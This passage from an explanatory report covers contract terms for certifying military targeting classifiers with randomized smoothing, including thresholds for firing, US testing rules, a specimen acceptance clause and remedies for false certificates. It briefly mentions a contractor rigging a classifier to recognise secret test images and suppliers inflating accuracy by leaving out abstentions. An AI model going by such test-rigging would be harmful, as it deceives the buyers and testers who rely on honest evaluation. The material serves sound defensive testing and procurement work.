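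When there is no time for another look, how sure an operator should be before firing depends on how much worse it is to strike a harmless vehicle than to let a hostile one go. If it is ten times as bad, firing makes sense only when the chance that the vehicle is hostile is above 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The 18% chance after an abstention is far below both thresholds.

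If missing a real threat is ten times as bad as firing by mistake, as it might be for a missile heading towards a crowded ship, the threshold falls to about 9%. Firing would seem justified at 18%, but also at the 10% estimated before the aid was used. The case for firing comes from the stakes and from how common threats are in that situation, and the abstention adds almost nothing to it. The calculation also leaves out the legal presumption in favour of civilians, which a commander can't set aside just because the numbers favour firing.

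Directive 3000.09 does not require senior officials to approve certain weapons, including operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical attacks by missiles and other equipment. The stop-or-ask clause still applies to these weapons. Nobody will have a minute to review a picture during such an attack, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the weapon does when its classifier abstains, and when other evidence, such as speed and course, is enough to fire.

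Even then, a short wait can prevent a mistake. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the aircraft had not responded to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the battery's crew had delayed firing.

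## Writing the terms into a military contract

A contract can settle most of these questions before delivery. No public US contract or official guide appears to set terms for a certified radius or an abstention rate, so a buyer will find little wording to copy. Existing rules cover who tests a military AI system and on what data, and a clause on smoothing can build on those rules.

### Current rules on testing military AI

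The most useful rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, the usual way to train image classifiers. Test agencies must hold back an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes unfamiliar examples. Live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack, must include evasion, meaning attempts to deceive the system. Adversarial images are one form of evasion.

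The manual also calls for metrics such as accuracy, which its glossary defines as the percentage of a model's predictions or classifications over a dataset that are correct. The definition doesn't specify how to treat abstentions, which are arguably not predictions. On the ImageNet results with 100 copies, a supplier could claim 65% accuracy by including abstentions in the total or 74% by excluding them.

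The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect in February and covers tests against cyberattack. (The Department of Defense became the Department of War in late 2025.) It requires test teams independent of the developers. Before the government accepts a product, the team recommends accepting it or returning it for repair, and the contract must specify what the contractor has to fix after a rejection. The manual's brief entry on AI tells testers to consider poisoned training data, altered analytics and theft of the model.

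The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closest to covering certificates, because it recommends mathematically rigorous techniques, called formal methods, alongside physical testing. It also discusses the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) test frameworks, which divide testing into four areas: the model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people and its performance in operations. Certified accuracy falls under model testing, but abstentions affect all four areas.

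Other guidance is less specific. A Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists adversarial testing and quantified risks among its methods. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for responsible AI, includes a question about whether anyone has tested the system against natural and adversarial perturbations. A supplier could truthfully answer yes after testing it against one weak attack. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, list appendices on contracts and on AI-enabled systems in the department's cyber-test guidance. Standard wording would fit naturally in these appendices.

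*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which the Secretary of War called for the military to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion in procurement. The memorandum also set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. This is a good reason to put the test in the contract, because the board could presumably waive a testing rule in a manual, while a term in a signed contract normally stays in force until the contracting officer modifies it.

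The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 moves towards more control. Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. Courtney names model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks among the threats it lists, but does not name evasion of image classifiers. Section 1513 calls for a security framework that extends existing cybersecurity rules for contractors. Section 1533 creates a team that has until June 2027 to produce a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures.

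Until then, according to Courtney, each service sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests, and one service's approval carries no formal weight with another. Courtney is right that current rules don't make adversarial testing a formal phase of model testing. The 2024 manual makes it optional in that phase, but the manual's live-fire rules require evasion tests.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements principles that require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, but it too appears to leave the measures and pass marks to each project.

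### The terms a clause must fix

The table lists the terms a smoothing clause needs and an example of what can happen if the contract omits each one.

| Term | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Noise level (σ) | The supplier quotes the best score at each radius from a different model |
| Copies per image in the test | With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, no image can reach a radius of 0.5 |
| Copies per image in service | The product passes with 100,000 copies, then votes with 100 and abstains far more often |
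| Failure probability (α) | The supplier raises α to get larger radii and fewer abstentions |
| Interval method | An unsound estimator reports radii that the votes don't support |
| Radius, with its units | The same number can describe very different protection |
| Test set | The supplier chooses easy images or near-identical video frames |
| Counting rule | The supplier leaves abstentions out of the score |
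| Coverage floor | The product answers only the easiest images |
| Answer radius | Slightly altered images keep their certificates but get no answer |
| Retest rule | A poor model passes by luck after enough attempts |

The units of the radius need particular care. Many networks divide each colour channel by its typical spread, which is about 0.23 for ImageNet, so a radius of 0.5 measured after that step is only about 0.11 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

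The radius also depends on image size. Suppose a product shrinks each image by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. The averaging also shrinks any perturbation to a quarter of its length or less, so a radius of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 2.0 on the original. Both figures describe the same protection, but 2.0 looks stronger. The contract should therefore state the brightness scale and the image size at which the tester measures the radius.

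### Who controls the test

The buyer, or a laboratory working for it, should hold the images, draw the noise and count the votes. The 2024 manual already has a similar rule, which requires test agencies to withhold their data with the help of a "trusted agent". Keeping the images secret prevents a supplier from building a classifier that recognises them.

Even if the test data is secret, the labelling rules should be public. Courtney notes that the services label their data in different ways. If one collection calls an armoured ambulance a "truck" and another calls it an "armoured vehicle", a model trained on the first will have its label marked wrong when tested on the second. The contract should include the labelling rules and a few sample images that aren't in the test.

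To draw its own noise, the tester needs access to the base classifier, but a sealed product may expose only the result of the vote. The contract should require a test port that accepts a noisy image and returns the base classifier's label. Under the 2024 manual, test agencies should also seek access to the trained parameters through the contract. The parameters are necessary for a strong attack test but not for certification.

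The classifier behind the port must also be the one the product uses. The tester can check this by running PREDICT through the port and comparing the answers with those of the complete product. On images with a clear vote, the two should almost always agree. Both must treat noisy values below 0 or above 1 the same way. If the port clips them and the product doesn't, the tester has certified a different classifier from the one in the product.

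A contractor who doubts the result should be able to recompute it. The tester can keep every vote count and the secret seed that generated the noise, and let the contractor's engineers rerun the calculation at the government's laboratory so that the images never leave the building.

### A specimen clause

The following wording is for a targeting aid that has about two seconds for each image. All the numbers are illustrative.

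1. The product adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to images of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The Government draws 1,000 labelled images at random, at most one from any video clip, from a collection that the Contractor has not seen.
3. The Government runs CERTIFY on each image, with 100 copies to choose the label and 100,000 to certify it, at α = 0.001. It uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound and the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p).
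4. The delivered product runs PREDICT once on each image, with 1,000 copies at α = 0.001, and takes no more than two seconds.
5. The product passes if CERTIFY gives at least 729 images the correct label with a radius of 0.56 or more, and if PREDICT abstains on no more than 81 images and mislabels no more than 81.
6. If the product fails, the Contractor may submit it once more. The Government then uses 1,000 new images and the same pass marks.
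7. If the Contractor changes the model, the image processing, σ or the number of copies, the Government may repeat the affected parts of the test before it accepts the change.
8. Up to four false certificates among the test images do not make the product defective. If anyone demonstrates five or more, the Government may repeat the test and require the Contractor to correct any fault in the product.

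The pass marks are set for a buyer who wants at least 70% of images certified, at most 10% abstentions and at most 10% wrong answers. The marks are stricter than those percentages to keep the buyer's risk to about 5% across both attempts. With 1,000 copies in service, the certified radius of 0.56 gives the buyer an answer radius of 0.50.

Suppose two contractors submit products with these results:

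| Result on 1,000 images | Pass mark | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at radius 0.56 | at least 729 | 748 | 761 |
| Right answers from PREDICT | none | 861 | 852 |
| Wrong answers | at most 81 | 78 | 52 |
| Abstentions | at most 81 | 61 | 96 |

The first product passes. The second fails because it abstained on 96 images, although it earned more certificates and gave fewer wrong answers. Its contractor will probably complain, and can point out that 94.2% of the second product's answers were right, compared with 91.7% of the first's.

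The complaint has some merit, because a buyer who cares mostly about wrong labels might well prefer the second product. But that buyer should have set a looser limit on abstentions from the start. Changing the limit after seeing the results would be unfair to the first contractor and would undo the statistical protection.

If the second product's true abstention rate is 9.6%, it has only about a 6% chance of meeting the abstention limit on a retest if resubmitted unchanged. The contractor would do better to train the model on more noisy images before the retest. Using more noisy copies of each image would also reduce abstentions, but the product would soon take more than two seconds per image.

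### Changes that void the result

Retraining creates a new base classifier, so the whole test must be repeated. The same applies to a change in σ or in how the product resizes images. Under the 2024 manual, evaluators should consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for different hardware, and either step also produces a new base classifier for smoothing. The contract can identify the tested model by a cryptographic hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does.

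If the product uses fewer noisy copies of each image in service, the certified count still holds because the base classifier is the same, but the PREDICT results no longer apply. Going from 1,000 copies to 100, for example, cuts the answer radius of an image certified at 0.56 from 0.50 to 0.38. The tester can rerun PREDICT on 1,000 images in under three minutes at the speed Cohen and colleagues measured. An increase in copies needs the same check because it can turn abstentions into wrong answers.

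Frequent updates are harder to accommodate. If the 30-day target led the contractor to replace its model every month, the buyer could easily manage the computing, since each full test would take about 31 hours on one graphics card, but it might struggle to find 12,000 new labelled images a year. The buyer can reuse images for longer if it tells the contractor only the totals and never which images failed, though totals still reveal some information over many tests. A sensible policy would reserve new images for large changes and limit how often the contractor can submit small ones.

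### When an accepted certificate proves false

Suppose the first product enters service, and a researcher later finds a perturbation of length 0.4 that changes the smoothed classifier's label on one of the certified test images. That image's certificate was false, but at α = 0.001 the contract allowed an average of up to one such error per 1,000 images, so a single case is no evidence that anything went wrong.

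If the certification was sound, the chance of five or more false certificates among the 1,000 test images is at most 0.4%, so the specimen clause uses five as the trigger. At that point, a faulty noise generator, rounding errors or a classifier rigged for the test are more likely explanations than chance. The government should investigate its own equipment first, because it drew the noise under this clause.

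To prove even one case, the researcher must supply the altered image, and the tester must show that the smoothed classifier gives it a different label. A vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the image at α = 10⁻⁶ would normally be enough to show this.

The legal consequences depend on the inspection clause. Federal Acquisition Regulation clause 52.246-2, the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supply contracts, makes acceptance conclusive except in cases of latent defects, fraud, or gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but could not have been discovered by a reasonable inspection. If an exception applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the product at no extra charge, or to repay a fair part of the price.

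The rewrite of the regulation, which began in 2025, appears to keep this rule. Agencies first adopted the new text through deviations, before formal rulemaking, so a cautious buyer would print the inspection clause in full instead of citing it by number.

A chance false certificate is probably not a latent defect under the specimen clause. The contractor promised a product that would pass a described test, and the product passed. The contract also stated the error rate, which makes it hard to call the error hidden. This could change if the contract instead promised that "no perturbation shorter than 0.56 will change the label" on a certified image. Every false certificate would then break that promise, whatever α was. A contractor who understands smoothing should refuse that wording or charge heavily for it.

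If the noise generator in the contractor's software has a fault that ordinary tests miss, the buyer has a reasonable claim of latent defect. The fraud exception applies if the contractor rigged the classifier to recognise test images.

The hardest case is a model that passed by luck. Suppose later testing shows that its true certified rate is 67%, below the 70% the buyer wanted. The shortfall existed at acceptance, and a test larger than 1,000 images probably would have revealed it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the inspection was reasonable. The parties can avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance that a pass is conclusive on the rate, or by adding a warranty with a second test after, say, six months of use.

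### Commercial purchases and other agreements

Courtney notes that many AI contracts buy commercial products. These contracts normally carry a different inspection clause. The usual version lets the government demand repair or replacement after acceptance, but only within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have. The government must also act before any substantial change in the item's condition, unless the defect caused the change. This second condition suits a truck better than a model, because a contractor could argue that last month's retraining was a substantial change and ended the buyer's rights. The buyer should keep a sealed copy of every accepted version and state in the contract that updates don't end claims about earlier versions.

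The Pentagon also buys prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. No standard inspection clause applies to them automatically, so the parties must write their own rules on acceptance, latent defects and time limits. Payment often follows milestones, and passing the smoothing test can be one of them. The Department of War requires programme managers to include cyber-test requirements in both other transactions and ordinary contracts, but a requirement to test doesn't determine who pays if a defect appears later.

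### Contractors' objections

Cost is the most obvious objection. The test itself is cheap, but in service the product has to classify 1,000 noisy copies of every image. This takes more hardware and power and produces more heat, and a vehicle or drone has limited capacity for all three. Training for noise can also lower accuracy on clean images. The buyer can find out what the guarantee costs by asking for prices with and without the clause. Retests needn't cost the buyer much, since the standard fixed-price clause lets the government charge the contractor for extra testing after a rejection. Most of that charge would be for labelling new images.

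A contractor may also object that the radius measures the wrong thing, because a certificate doesn't cover camouflage nets and paying for it leaves less money for photographing vehicles under them. This objection is largely right for a camera whose images go straight to the classifier. A certificate is worth more when images pass through networks or come from outside suppliers, because digital tampering is much more plausible there. If the budget covers only one kind of test and the enemy can reach the vehicle but not the image file, the buyer should probably choose the physical test.

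The third complaint is that a good product can fail by chance. Suppose a product's true rates are 75% certified, 7% wrong answers and 7% abstentions, all better than the buyer's limits. It meets the certified limit about 94% of the time and each of the other two about 92% of the time, so it meets all three at least 78% of the time. With the retest, its overall chance of passing is at least 95%.

Contractors whose products are closer to the limits will find that less reassuring. A product that truly abstains on 9.6% of images complies with the 10% limit but will usually fail the test. The buyer can offer a larger test of 4,000 images, which raises the passing mark for abstentions from 8.1% to about 9%. Because only PREDICT needs the extra images, the run takes less than two hours. The product would still fail most of the time, since showing that a 9.6% rate is below 10% takes far more images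 than either side is likely to have.
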